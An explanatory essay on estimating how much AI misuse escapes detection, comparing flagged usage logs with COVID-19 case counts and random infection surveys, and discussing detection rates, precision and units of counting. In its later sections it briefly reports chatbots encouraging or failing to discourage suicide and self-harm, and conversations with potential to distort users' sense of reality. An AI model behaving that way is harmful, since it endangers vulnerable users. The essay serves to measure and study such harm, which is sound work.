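# Estimating how much AI misuse goes undetected: flagged usage logs, random audits and the lesson of the infection fatality ratio

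## Why a count of flags is not a count of misuse

Companies that run AI systems like ChatGPT and Claude forbid some uses, such as planning violence or developing weapons, and search their traffic for users who break the rules. Misuse here means any use that breaks a stated set of rules, most often the provider's usage policy. A flag is a mark that an automated system or a human reviewer puts on a conversation or account to indicate possible misuse.

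Providers publish some of what the search turns up, mostly as counts. Anthropic, which makes Claude, banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026; for the half-year before, Anthropic had reported 1.45 million. The figure rose almost eightfold. Misuse may have risen eightfold too, or the company may have become better at finding it, or Claude may simply have had more users, and the two counts fit any of these stories. (They also include bans for breaking other rules, such as the policy on which regions Claude serves.)

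Turning a count of flags into a rate requires knowing the total amount of misuse, both caught and uncaught. Epidemiologists had the same problem early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when they knew who had tested positive but not how many people had caught the virus. Testing people at random gave them a better estimate of that total. A random audit, in which reviewers read a random sample of all conversations, might do the same for AI misuse.

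### Where flags come from

Most of the tools that flag possible misuse are software. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists classifiers (programs that sort content into categories), reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal material. According to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), the company's classifiers are themselves Claude models, prompted or fine-tuned to detect particular kinds of violation, and several can run at once during a conversation. Users and outside parties also send in reports. Trained staff then review flagged activity, and OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says they read it in context and may dismiss it as low-risk or as no violation.

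Other cases come from investigators. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, they start with leads from detection tools, enforcement staff, intelligence partners and open sources, then work out what an actor was doing and how.

All of this effort goes to conversations that already seem suspicious for some reason. A classifier flags conversations that resemble the misuse its makers had in mind. Users report what alarms them, and someone who wants help with a fraud is unlikely to report their own conversation. Investigators follow what looks serious or new, and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) warns that its case studies are not typical misuse. None of these methods gives every conversation a known chance of selection, as a random sample requires. Reviewing flagged conversations more carefully does not reveal the misuse that was missed, because that misuse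 is in conversations that were never flagged.

*On Identifying and Mitigating Bias* (2020) made the same point about hospital data on COVID-19. Hospital reporting had a sampling frame, the list or log from which a sample comes, and no one could tell from data inside the frame alone what was happening outside it.

### The same gap in disease statistics

The World Health Organization's brief *Estimating mortality from COVID-19* (2020) defines two measures of how deadly a disease is. The case fatality ratio (CFR) is deaths divided by confirmed cases. The infection fatality ratio (IFR) is deaths divided by all infections, detected or not. The two differ because many infections are never confirmed. People may have mild symptoms or none, they may not be able to reach a clinic easily, doctors may mistake the illness for influenza, or a health service short of tests may keep them for the very sick.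 By August 2020, crude CFRs ranged from under 0.1% to over 25% across countries, while estimates of the IFR were settling at around 0.5% to 1%.

A small example from Sánchez-Romero, di Lego and colleagues (2021), in *An indirect method to monitor the fraction of people ever infected*, shows how the pieces fit. In a population of 1,000 people, 100 catch the disease, testing detects 30 of them, and 1 dies. The CFR is 1 in 30, or 3.3%. The IFR is 1 in 100, or 1%. The share of infections that become confirmed cases, called ascertainment, is 30 in 100, or 30%. The three numbers are tied together:

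IFR = deaths / infections
= (confirmed cases / infections) × (deaths / confirmed cases)
= ascertainment × CFR

In the example, 30% of 3.3% is 1%.

The middle line multiplies and divides by the number of confirmed cases, so the algebra is sound, but the data can still make the result wrong. Both ratios have to count the same deaths. Suppose one of the 70 people whom testing missed also dies, and nobody connects the death with the disease. The true IFR is now 2%, but ascertainment times the reported CFR still gives 1%. The confirmed cases also have to be real infections, from the same population and period as the deaths, and their outcomes have to be known. In a growing epidemic, some patients already in the case count will die later, so a CFR calculated too early is too low. Sánchez-Romero and colleagues therefore used only US states where the death toll had almost stopped growing and at least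 500 people had died.

Even with perfect data, the CFR is a poor estimate of the death rate among undetected infections. Very sick people are more likely to get tested than people with only a cough, so severe cases are overrepresented in the confirmed count. Applying the 3.3% from the example to the 70 undetected infections would predict about two more deaths, but there were none.

The formula can also be used in reverse. Dividing a good estimate of the IFR by the reported CFR gives ascertainment, without testing anyone at random in the place concerned. Sánchez-Romero and colleagues did this for 20 states, using IFRs from an epidemic model, and concluded with 90% probability that in 15 of them testing had found fewer than half of all infections by September 2020. *Early Phase of the COVID-19 Outbreak in Hungary and Post-Lockdown Scenarios* used a similar division with a benchmark IFR and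 noted that it requires a strong assumption, that missed cases explain the whole gap between the two ratios and an older population or worse hospitals explain none of it. The state estimates put the IFR at 0.69% in Utah, which had the youngest population, and at 1.25% in Florida, which had the oldest, so using Utah's figure for Florida would have put Florida's ascertainment 45% too low.

*Estimation of the fraction of COVID-19 infected people* put the share of infections confirmed as cases at 5% in Italy and 99% in Qatar for the period up to September 2020. At those rates, 1,000 confirmed cases meant about 20,000 infections in Italy and about 1,010 in Qatar. Comparing the two countries' case counts was therefore a poor way to tell where the virus had spread further.

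### Carrying the terms over

Each quantity has a counterpart in AI misuse.

| Disease | AI misuse |
|---|---|
| Infections | All misuse, caught or not |
| Confirmed cases | Correctly flagged misuse |
| Deaths | Harms that result from misuse |
| Ascertainment: confirmed cases / infections | Detection rate: correctly flagged misuse / all misuse |
| CFR: deaths / confirmed cases | Harm per detected act of misuse |
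| IFR: deaths / infections | Harm per act of misuse |

The detection rate, also called recall or sensitivity, is the counterpart of ascertainment. The IFR measures severity, so its counterpart is harm per act of misuse. The detection rate is easily mistaken for the IFR's counterpart because the IFR is the well-known figure that random testing helped to estimate. Misuse monitoring most obviously lacks the equivalent of the IFR's denominator, the total number of acts of misuse, which is needed to calculate both the detection rate and harm per act.

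The parallel is weakest at the second row. A confirmed case usually rests on a laboratory test. Those tests also made errors, and Manski and Molinari (2020), in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, allow for imperfect accuracy as well as missing tests when they bound the infection rate. But a flag is only a suspicion, and when misuse is rare, most flags can easily be wrong. The table therefore pairs confirmed cases with correctly flagged misuse and leaves out the raw flags.

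### A platform with known numbers

In this invented example, a platform handles 100 million conversations in a month, and 10,000 of them are misuse. Its flagging system marks 50,000 conversations, of which 6,000 are misuse. A real provider would not know all the figures in the table below.

| | Misuse | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 6,000 | 44,000 | 50,000 |
| Not flagged | 4,000 | 99,946,000 | 99,950,000 |
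| Total | 10,000 | 99,990,000 | 100,000,000 |

The basic measures all come from these cells:

- Prevalence is the share of all conversations that are misuse: 10,000 out of 100 million, or 0.01%.
- The detection rate is the share of misuse that the system flags: 6,000 out of 10,000, or 60%.
- Precision is the share of flagged conversations that really are misuse: 6,000 out of 50,000, or 12%.
- The false positive rate is the share of innocent conversations that the system wrongly flags: 44,000 out of 99.99 million, or 0.044%.

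The system wrongly flags fewer than one innocent conversation in 2,000, yet 88% of its flags are wrong because innocent conversations outnumber misuse by 9,999 to 1. Even a tiny error rate among them produces 44,000 false flags, more than seven for every correct one.

Flags cover 0.05% of traffic. Anyone who read that as the rate of misuse would be five times too high, and would at the same time overlook the 4,000 cases, 40% of all misuse, that the system missed. The two errors pull in opposite directions, so it is not possible to know in advance whether a raw flag count is too high or too low. The exact relation is

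misuse = flags × precision / detection rate

which here gives 50,000 × 0.12 / 0.60 = 10,000.

A provider can learn two of the three terms on the right from its own flags. It can count the flags, and it can estimate their precision by having reviewers check a sample, to the extent that the reviewers judge correctly. It can't learn the detection rate this way, because that depends on the 4,000 missed cases, which lie among almost 100 million conversations that raised no flag. If the system had missed 94,000 cases instead, total misuse would be 100,000 cases, the detection rate would be 6%, and prevalence would be ten times as high, at 0.1%. The provider would still see 50,000 flags, 6,000 of them correct.

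### Harms are harder to count than deaths

Suppose that people trace 30 harms, such as completed frauds, to the month's misuse, and count each misusing conversation as one act. Harm per detected act is 30 in 6,000, or 0.5%. Harm per act is 30 in 10,000, or 0.3%. This equals the detection rate times harm per detected act, just as the IFR equals ascertainment times the CFR. The calculation is correct only if the 30 harms are all that occurred, including any from the 4,000 conversations that the system missed.

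For COVID-19 the matching assumption was tolerable. Feikin, Widdowson and Mulholland (2020), in *Estimating the Percentage of a Population Infected with SARS-CoV-2*, used reported deaths because they were usually more reliable than reported cases and depended less on how much testing a country did. *Reconstructing the course of the COVID-19 epidemic over 2020* estimated 404,214 deaths in the United States by 1 January 2021. The official count was 348,055, about 86% of that estimate. Testing caught a much smaller share of infections. *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 infections from deaths, confirmed cases, tests, and random surveys* found that it had confirmed about 1 in 2.3, or 43%, by March 2021. Countries also classified deaths differently, and *To test or not to test?* points out that the United Kingdom recorded deaths after a positive test as COVID-19 deaths even where the virus was not the direct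 cause. Still, the number of deaths was fairly well known, and most of the uncertainty in the infection fatality ratio came from the number of infections.

With AI misuse, the numerator is uncertain too. The main public records of AI harm are incident databases, which mostly collect news stories. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe a funnel of six stages between a harm and its entry in such a database. Someone has to be able to detect the harm and recognise that AI had a part in it. A record has to survive and reach a person who reports it. The report then has to be collected and fall within the database's scope. Losses compound across the stages. If half of the harms reaching each stage got through, the database would hold 1.6% of all harms.

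The incidents that get recorded are also a skewed sample. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) notes that media-based databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies. Slow harms such as growing dependency rarely produce a reportable event, as *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) found with incidents involving children. The skew also changes over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes two opposing pressures on one such database, in which public attention to AI brings in more reports while growing familiarity makes each incident less newsworthy. It guesses that under-reporting is much the larger effect.

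Mengesha and colleagues estimated how many conversations a year in the United States involve a chatbot encouraging, or failing to discourage, suicide or self-harm. (This is a failure of the system more than misuse by the user, but the counting problem is the same.) After they removed duplicates and general trend stories, one large database held four individual harms for 2025. By applying OpenAI's published percentages to the whole market, they estimated about 4 million such conversations that year. The two figures do not measure quite the same thing, since the database mostly picks up conversations that ended in injury or a lawsuit, and the estimate is rough. Even so, nobody could derive the estimate from the database count without outside information. A denominator is also needed to see how the rate of harm changed. They estimated that harmful conversations rose by a factor of about 1.7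 from 2024 to 2025, but conversations in which people sought this kind of support roughly tripled, so the rate of harm per conversation fell.

Deliberate misuse is even harder to measure with this method, because attackers do not disclose what they do and failed attacks go unreported. When Mengesha and colleagues applied it to cyberattacks and deepfake scams, they could not classify the trend in either.

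On the example platform, the number of harms and the number of acts are both uncertain, so harm per act is too. If only a tenth of harms are discovered, the true number is 300 and harm per act is 3%. If the 30 known harms are the full total but the detection rate is 6%, there were 100,000 acts and harm per act is 0.03%. These estimates differ by a factor of 100, and a provider that knew only its flags, their precision and the 30 known harms could not choose between them.

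This also rules out running the formula backwards to estimate the detection rate. Dividing the IFR by the CFR gave a usable estimate of the share of infections that were detected because researchers could estimate the IFR separately and the death counts were roughly right. For AI misuse, there is no established figure for harm per act, and the known harms are an unknown fraction of the total. The detection rate has to be estimated another way, most directly by examining conversations that nobody flagged.

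## How random testing found the missing infections

Researchers tested people for COVID-19 who had not asked for a test, much as an auditor might read AI conversations that had not been flagged. They chose names or addresses at random, invited those people to give a sample, and estimated the total number of infections from the share who tested positive.

Researchers used two kinds of survey. Antibody surveys test blood for proteins the immune system makes in response to an infection, so they count people who have had the virus at some point. Swab surveys test the nose and throat for the virus itself, so they count people who have it now.

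Antibody surveys can miss very recent infections, because antibodies take time to develop, and old ones, because antibodies fade. More than 95% of patients with symptoms have detectable antibodies within 17 to 19 days of falling ill, according to Levin, Hanage and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the age specificity of infection fatality rates for COVID-19*. Swab surveys can't detect anyone who has already cleared the virus. *Identification of undetected SARS-CoV-2 infections by clustering of Nucleocapsid antibody trajectories* compared the two methods in a large UK household survey. Swabs alone missed an estimated 25.8% of infections, antibody tests alone missed 28.6%, and the two together missed 7.4%.

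Swab results also need converting into new infections, because someone who tests positive today may have caught the virus yesterday or two weeks ago. Eales, Haw and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 infection hospitalisation and infection fatality ratios over 23 months*, assumed that people test positive for 14 days on average and that a swab detects 79% of those who carry the virus. On those assumptions, if 1% of a random sample tests positive, about 1.27% of the population carries the virus and about 0.09% catches it each day. In England, with about 56.6 million people, that is about 51,000 new infections a day. Dividing the day's confirmed cases by that number gives ascertainment. An error in either constant causes a proportional error in the result, and Eales and colleagues thought both had probably changed as new variants and vaccines arrived.

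### Two surveys of England

The Office for National Statistics (ONS), the UK's statistics agency, started its COVID-19 Infection Survey on 26 April 2020. *The cumulative incidence and infection hospitalisation risk of SARS-CoV-2 by variant* (2026) describes the design. The ONS selected private households at random from a commercial address list, and about 13% of them took part. At the start it also approached households from its earlier surveys, and about half of those took part. Study workers visited each home to collect swabs, weekly for the first month and then monthly. Some households also gave blood for antibody tests. By March 2023 the survey had enrolled 451,079 people in England. It excluded care homes, hospitals and other communal establishments. According to *An analysis of 45 large-scale wastewater sites in England*, the ONS planned to test 150,000 people every two weeks in October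 2020.

Imperial College London's REACT-1 study took its sample from a different list, the National Health Service (NHS) record of everyone registered with a general practitioner. Riley, Atchison and colleagues (2021) explain in *REal-time Assessment of Community Transmission (REACT) of SARS-CoV-2 virus* that this list covers nearly the whole population and includes each person's name, address, age and sex. About once a month from May 2020 to March 2022, the team wrote to several hundred thousand people on the list and posted a swab kit to those who signed up. Each round took a fresh sample. *Health inequalities in risk of SARS-CoV-2 infection in England's second wave* notes that the team chose only one person per household, so that a family outbreak could not count several times. Atchison, Gilby and colleagues (2025) report in *Strategies to Increase Response Rate and Reduce Nonresponse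 Bias* that 14.0 million invitations over 19 rounds brought in 2.5 million valid swabs, a response rate of 17.9%. The rate was 30.5% in the first round, during a national lockdown, and later fell as low as 11.7%.

A low response rate biases the result only if the people who reply differ from those who don't. Suppose 18% of those invited reply, and 1% of those who reply are infected, compared with 2% of those who don't. The true prevalence is 1.82%, but the survey gives 1%. Inviting ten times as many people would narrow the margin of error, but the survey would still give 1%.

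REACT-1's sample had too few young people, men, members of ethnic minorities and residents of deprived areas. The team gave more weight to replies from these groups, but that works only if, say, the young men who reply resemble the young men who don't. Atchison and colleagues thought the study probably still underestimated prevalence, because the missing groups had lower vaccination rates and more infections. Among people aged 18 to 22, offering £30 raised the share who returned a swab from 3.4% to 18.2%.

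Other early surveys each covered one community with a severe outbreak. In April 2020, researchers invited all 1,867 residents of Ischgl, an Austrian ski resort, and tested 79% of them. *High SARS-CoV-2 seroprevalence in children and adults in the Austrian ski resort* reports that 42.4% had antibodies, and that 83.7% of those people had never been diagnosed. In the German community of Gangelt, *Infection fatality rate of SARS-CoV2 in a super-spreading event in Germany* estimates that 15.5% of 919 participants had been infected, while only 2.4% reported an earlier positive test.

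*The local burden of disease during the first wave* compared confirmed cases in England with the pilot phase of the ONS survey, and Eales and colleagues compared them with REACT-1.

| Survey | Period | Share of infections confirmed | Infections per confirmed case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ischgl | April 2020 | 16% | 6.1 |
| Gangelt | Spring 2020 | 15% | 6.5 |
| ONS pilot, England | May to June 2020 | 25% | 4.0 |
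| REACT-1, England | May to December 2020 | 28% | 3.5 |
| REACT-1, England | January to July 2021 | 58% | 1.7 |
| REACT-1, England | September 2021 to March 2022 | 34% | 3.0 |

The ONS figure is rough, with a 95% interval from 13% to 58%. But REACT-1 gave about 20% for May and June 2020, so the two surveys roughly agreed even though they used different lists and recruitment methods.

The table also shows how quickly ascertainment can change. In England it rose from about 20% to about 30% after mass community testing began in July 2020, nearly doubled in the first half of 2021, and fell when the Omicron variant spread and home tests ran short. Multiplying every later case count by a ratio measured once would have given badly wrong estimates of infections within months.

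The same problem arises when estimating earlier infections. *The local burden of disease during the first wave* estimated how many cases wider testing would have found in the earlier weeks of the epidemic, applied its 25% detection rate to them, and arrived at 1.3 million infections for the whole first wave. The ONS blood samples suggested a much higher total, with 6.3% of England's population, or about 3.6 million people, having caught the virus by 1 May 2020. The antibody figure is probably the better guide because it comes from people who were infected during those weeks, though the sample was only 3,298 people.

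### Why estimates of the IFR differed threefold

Even with infections counted, published estimates of the infection fatality ratio (deaths divided by infections) were far apart in late 2020. John Ioannidis, an epidemiologist at Stanford University, reported in the *Bulletin of the World Health Organization* that the median across 51 locations was 0.27%, or 0.23% after a correction for types of antibody that some tests did not look for. Meyerowitz-Katz and Merone had pooled 26 studies and arrived at 0.68%, and the six studies with a low risk of bias gave 0.76%. *Robust estimates of the true (population) infection rate for COVID-19* (Phipps, Grafton and Kompas, 2020) discusses the 0.68% figure. Among 10 million infected people, there would be 23,000 deaths at a ratio of 0.23% and 68,000 at 0.68%.

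Part of the gap came from the choice of surveys. Ioannidis accepted surveys of blood donors and some groups of patients, as long as they covered at least 500 people. Levin, Meyerowitz-Katz and their colleagues rejected both groups, pointing to places where such surveys gave higher infection rates than a random sample. In England, 8.5% of blood donors had antibodies, against 5.4% of a random sample. In Utah, the figure was 2.2% in blood left over from commercial laboratories and 0.96% in a random sample. Overestimating infections makes the estimated IFR too low. Ioannidis had expected surveys of blood donors to underestimate infections, because donors tend to be healthier than average.

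In Tokyo, the estimated IFR could vary greatly depending on who was tested. Of 1,071 patients at urgent care clinics, 41 (3.8%) tested positive, compared with two (0.1%) in a random sample of nearly 2,000 residents. The city had recorded roughly 270 COVID-19 deaths by mid-June 2020, so the clinic figure implies an IFR of about 0.05% and the random sample one of about 2%. Neither estimate is reliable, because the clinic patients were not typical of Tokyo and the random sample had only two positives. But even the top of the random survey's range for infections, 0.37%, implies an IFR of about 0.5%, ten times the IFR implied by the clinic tests.

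Levin and colleagues were not entirely strict about which surveys they accepted. They kept surveys that used blood left over from laboratory tests, marking them as more prone to bias, and they counted New York's survey as representative although it had recruited customers at grocery stores. Later researchers also had to choose which surveys to use. *Variation in the COVID-19 infection–fatality ratio by age, time, and geography* (2022) started with 5,131 antibody surveys and used 2,073 for all ages combined and 718 for particular age groups.

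Volunteers can also bias a survey, because people who suspect they have been infected have a reason to sign up for a free test. In Luxembourg, 35 of 1,807 participants had antibodies, but 15 of the 35 had already tested positive, lived with a confirmed case or had direct contact with an infected person. When few people are infected, a handful of such volunteers can double the estimate. An early survey in Santa Clara County, California, raised the same concern, as well as concern about false positives. Bias can also lower the estimate. Ioannidis argued that surveys rarely reach prisoners, homeless people and nursing-home residents, among whom the virus was widespread, and so count too few infections and overstate the IFR.

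Fading antibodies have the same effect. Ioannidis therefore used the highest result where researchers had surveyed a place several times. He also raised the number of infections by a tenth for each of two antibody types that a survey had not measured. This second correction lowered his estimate from 0.27% to 0.23%, so it explains little of the disagreement.

Death counts were uncertain too. People who die of COVID-19 usually die weeks after catching it, and the death takes more time to reach the statistics. Ioannidis generally counted deaths up to one week after the midpoint of a survey, Meyerowitz-Katz and Merone up to ten days after its end, and Levin and colleagues up to four weeks after the midpoint. In New York the death count rose by 42% over those four weeks. Some countries also missed many deaths, which makes the IFR too low. *Inferring the COVID-19 infection fatality rate in the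 community-dwelling population* (Campbell and Gustafson, 2021) cites estimates based on how many more people died than in a normal year. They put the true toll at 2.4 times the official one in Iran and 4.5 times in Russia.

The remaining difference was largely about which populations the averages described. Ioannidis included many countries with young populations, while Levin and colleagues kept to advanced economies. In the places with more than 500 deaths per million people, Ioannidis's own corrected median was 0.57%, not far from 0.68%. (Grouping places by their death toll exaggerates the contrast somewhat, since a high IFR is one reason for a high toll.)

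### One average for very different risks

Levin and colleagues avoided a single figure and estimated the IFR as a function of age:

log₁₀(IFR in percent) = −3.27 + 0.0524 × age

Under this formula, the risk doubles about every six years of age and rises tenfold about every 19. It is roughly 0.01% at age 25, 0.4% at 55, 1.4% at 65 and 15% at 85.

The IFR of a whole population is an average of these risks, weighted by who catches the virus. For England in 2020, Eales and colleagues estimated an IFR of 0.059% for people under 65 and 5.4% for people aged 65 and over, about 91 times as high. Their overall figure of 0.67% is consistent with about 11% of infections being in the older group. If that share had been 5%, the overall IFR would have been 0.33%, and at 20% it would have been 1.1%, even though the risk to any given person would have been the same.

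Two places can therefore have very different IFRs even if both surveys are right, and a country can lower its IFR by keeping the virus away from older people. Age does not explain all the variation between places, though. Levin and colleagues attributed 87% of it to age structure and to which age groups caught the virus. Campbell and Gustafson found that they had forced their regression line through zero, and that an ordinary regression gave 43%.

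A single figure for harm per act of misuse would have the same weakness. If some kinds of misuse are far more dangerous than others, a change in how common each kind is will change the average, even if no kind has become more or less harmful.

### Uncertain infections and uncertain deaths

Campbell and Gustafson also tried to carry the uncertainty in both halves of the fraction through to the result. Their model has three steps for each place:

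positive tests ~ Binomial(people tested, infections / population)
infections ~ Binomial(population, infection rate)
deaths ~ Binomial(infections, IFR)

A binomial distribution describes how many times something happens in a fixed number of tries, like heads in a series of coin tosses. The first line allows for chance in who was sampled, and the third allows for chance in how many people died. In Gangelt, seven people had died, and the 95% interval for infections ran from 1,551 to 2,389. An early version of the Gangelt study divided seven by each end of that interval and gave an IFR between 0.29% and 0.45%. But with the same underlying risk, the number of deaths could easily have been four or eleven. Once the researchers allowed for that, the interval widened to 0.17% to 0.77%. Campbell and Gustafson say that Levin and colleagues made the same mistake for individual surveys, and that Ioannidis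 gave no interval for the median.

A survey's raw sample size can exaggerate its precision, because corrections for test errors and for households add uncertainty. Campbell and Gustafson therefore worked back from each survey's published interval to the size of a simple random sample that would have produced it. Spain's interval of 3.3% to 6.6%, for example, became 31 positives among 643 people. But as Ioannidis had pointed out, a careless survey that skips the corrections reports a narrower interval and so gets more weight. Using only surveys that other reviewers had rated highly reduces that risk but does not remove it.

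They entered deaths as a range, normally from the toll 14 days after a survey began to the toll 14 days after it ended, and widened it where official statistics were doubtful. For a national survey of India, the range was 4,172 to 45,766 deaths.

The model then assumes that the IFRs of different places vary around an average that depends on wealth and on the share of people over 65. It is Bayesian, so it starts with broad assumptions about the unknown quantities and narrows them as data come in. Campbell and Gustafson ran it on two lists of surveys compiled by different reviewers. For a population with the world's average age and wealth, the estimated IFRs were 0.31% (95% interval 0.16% to 0.53%) and 0.32% (0.19% to 0.47%). However, 13 of the 19 surveys on the shorter list were also on the longer one, a few of them in a different version, so the close match is weaker evidence than it looks.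 For the European Union's age and wealth, the estimates were 0.67% and 0.51%. These figures leave out people in care homes, who were especially likely to die, so they are lower than an IFR for everyone would be.

So estimates near 0.3% and 0.7% could both be reasonable, for different populations. Random testing did narrow the range enough to show that some claims about the virus were wrong, and it showed where the remaining disagreement came from, though it did not produce one correct IFR.

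### Four conditions that made random testing work

Researchers had two registers of the population, the NHS patient list and the ONS address list. Both had gaps, but together they covered nearly everyone in England, and the researchers knew which groups were missing. An AI provider's log is in one way a better register, because auditors don't lose part of their sample to people who decline to take part, but it omits conversations with other providers' models and with models that people run on their own computers.

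The researchers also had a laboratory test whose error rate they could measure. Before Riley and colleagues sent out home antibody tests, they planned to try them on NHS staff who had already tested positive for the virus, to see how often the tests missed infections. Most such checks used people who had had symptoms, so the tests may have done worse on mild cases. With misuse, a labeller often has to judge a user's purpose from the text alone, and no laboratory test can establish how often that judgement is wrong.

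Infections were common enough to turn up in samples of thousands of people. By 6 December 2020, about 13.5% of people in England had caught the virus. Even so, swab surveys gave imprecise estimates when few people were infected at any one time. The ONS planned to test 15,000 to 20,000 people in each English region, and at a prevalence of 0.1% the margin of error would have been about as large as the prevalence. On the example platform, where 0.01% of conversations are misuse, a random sample of 10,000 conversations would contain one case on average, and more than a third of such samples would contain none.

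Finally, announcing a survey does not make an infection harder to detect, although people sometimes tried to avoid being surveyed. Phipps and colleagues mention Australians who were reluctant to get a test even when sick, possibly because isolating would cost them earnings. People who misuse an AI system, however, can react to an audit by disguising their requests, spreading a task over several accounts or moving to a service that nobody audits.

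## Deciding what counts as one case of misuse

A survey of infections counts people who test positive, but an auditor of AI misuse first has to decide what to count. A fraudster might open two accounts and send forty messages to get one phishing email, and the auditor could record this as one case, two or forty. The auditor also needs rules for requests the model refused and for users whose purpose is unclear. Epidemiologists call a written set of such rules a case definition. Two reasonable definitions can give misuse rates more than 50 times apart for the same behaviour.

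### From messages to campaigns

In a hypothetical example, the owner of one account sends 200 messages in a month, ten in each of 20 conversations. Three of the messages break the usage policy, two in one conversation and one in another. Another 999 accounts are just as active and break no rules.

| Unit | Violating, this account | Rate for this account | Rate for all 1,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
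| Message | 3 of 200 | 1.5% | 0.0015% |
| Conversation | 2 of 20 | 10% | 0.01% |
| Account | 1 of 1 | 100% | 0.1% |

All the rates in the last column are correct, and the highest is 67 times the lowest. A whole conversation or account counts as misuse if it contains even one bad message, so larger units give higher rates.

Longer periods also raise the share of accounts that break the rules. If the three messages fall on two different days and every account is active daily, 0.0067% of accounts break the rules on an average day, compared with 0.1% over the month. Over a year, the figure would still be 0.1% if the same account offended every month, but 1.2% if a different one did each time. The share of messages that break the rules would average 0.0015% whether measured by day, month or year.

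A single message is the simplest unit to label. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) had an AI labeller judge one message at a time, using earlier messages only to clarify that message's meaning. The labeller also quoted the words that supported each decision, so someone checking the labels can see the evidence directly. But some misuse only becomes visible over many messages. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) points out that an ordinary request can mean something different after earlier signs of harmful intent, and that those signs may be in a separate conversation.

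Counting messages also gives the most weight to the heaviest users. *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (2026) analyses chat data from four users, one of whom supplied 79.1% of it. Messages from one conversation also tend to resemble each other, so an auditor learns less from a hundred of them than from a hundred messages from different conversations.

Counting by account suits a company that enforces its rules with bans, and Anthropic's ban totals do this. But people can share an account, and one person can have several. Researchers without login data have even more trouble telling users apart. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) grouped public ChatGPT-style conversations by scrambled internet address and dropped 3,099 addresses that looked like shared networks. Those were under 0.2% of the addresses but accounted for about a fifth of the conversations. The paper still describes the method as far less reliable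 than using logins.

Investigators often use an even larger unit, the actor or campaign. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) describes operations that used several ChatGPT accounts alongside social media accounts and other tools. Mengesha and colleagues cite data from Anthropic on 793 "threat actors" who broke its policies between March 2025 and February 2026. The median actor asked for help with about 15 different attack techniques.

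Campaigns are probably the closest of these units to the harm that people worry about. However, nobody has a list of innocent campaigns, so an auditor can count harmful campaigns but can't easily calculate their prevalence or draw a random sample of all campaigns. Conversations are a reasonable compromise for an audit because they hold more context than messages and a provider can list them all.

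### What OpenAI's mental-health figures count

A company can't estimate how common something is if it isn't looking for it. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, OpenAI did not at first see how widespread disturbing conversations were, because its investigators were looking for problems such as fraud, foreign influence and child exploitation.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) later estimated the prevalence of three kinds of distress, using two units. Although distress is not misuse, these are among the few prevalence figures an AI company has published.

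| Category | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users that month, according to ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*. The estimate for psychosis or mania therefore meant that about 560,000 people a week showed possible signs, which are not diagnoses.

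If both figures in a row use the same definition and cover the same week, dividing one by the other gives some extra information:

relevant messages per affected user
= (share of messages / share of users) × messages per average user

For psychosis or mania, the share of messages (0.01%) divided by the share of users (0.07%) is one seventh. If the average user sends 70 messages a week, an affected user sends about 10 that show possible signs. Those 10 would be one in seven of the affected user's messages if they write as much as the average user, or one in 35 if they write five times as much. Because of rounding alone, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 7% to 23%.

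The same division doesn't work for suicide, where it gives one third, because the two figures measure different things. The user figure covers explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit indicators and suicidal thoughts without a plan. Many of those messages may come from people outside the 0.15%.

Adding up the rows doesn't work either, because some users show signs of more than one problem. The share of weekly users in at least one category could be anywhere from 0.15%, if the groups overlap as much as possible, to 0.37%, if they don't overlap at all.

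OpenAI warned that with events this rare, small differences in measurement can change the numbers significantly. For example, its guide to mental-health conversations also describes milder signs, such as isolated delusions. If counting these signs added one message in every 10,000, the message figure for psychosis or mania would double. OpenAI also said that its estimates might change materially as its definitions, methods and users changed, and that later measurements might not be comparable with these. A rise from 0.07% to 0.10% would be hard to interpret unless the company also applied the old method to the new data.

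Figures from different companies are even easier to misread. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that the AI might distort users' beliefs, values or actions. Anthropic reports that severe potential for "reality distortion" appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, or 0.077%. This is close to OpenAI's 0.07%, but it is a share of conversations rather than users, and it measures the risk that a conversation distorts someone's view of reality, whether or not the person shows any sign of illness.

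### Requests, answers and harm

Misuse can mean what a user asked for, what the model provided, or what happened afterwards. Suppose users make 10,000 prohibited requests a month, and an update raises the number the model refuses from 7,000 to 9,000. Completed misuse falls from 3,000 cases to 1,000, while attempted misuse stays at 10,000. Someone judging the safeguards needs to count completed cases, but attempts are the relevant count for estimating how many people want to misuse the system.

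Published estimates can differ for the same reason. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that Americans sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm in about 12 million chatbot conversations in 2025, and that 4 million of these, a third, were harmful. A report could cite either number as the scale of the problem.

Refusals can also distort a count of messages. A user who gets a refusal may reword the request five times, so a stricter model could receive more violating messages from the same number of people. Counting each conversation once avoids most of this distortion, as long as the user doesn't start a new conversation for each attempt.

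Another choice is whether to count breaches of policy or cases of likely harm. Reviewers can check a case against a policy's wording. But if a provider bans a new category of use on 1 July, its rate of policy breaches will probably rise that month even if nobody behaves differently. Two providers with different policies will also get different rates from identical traffic.

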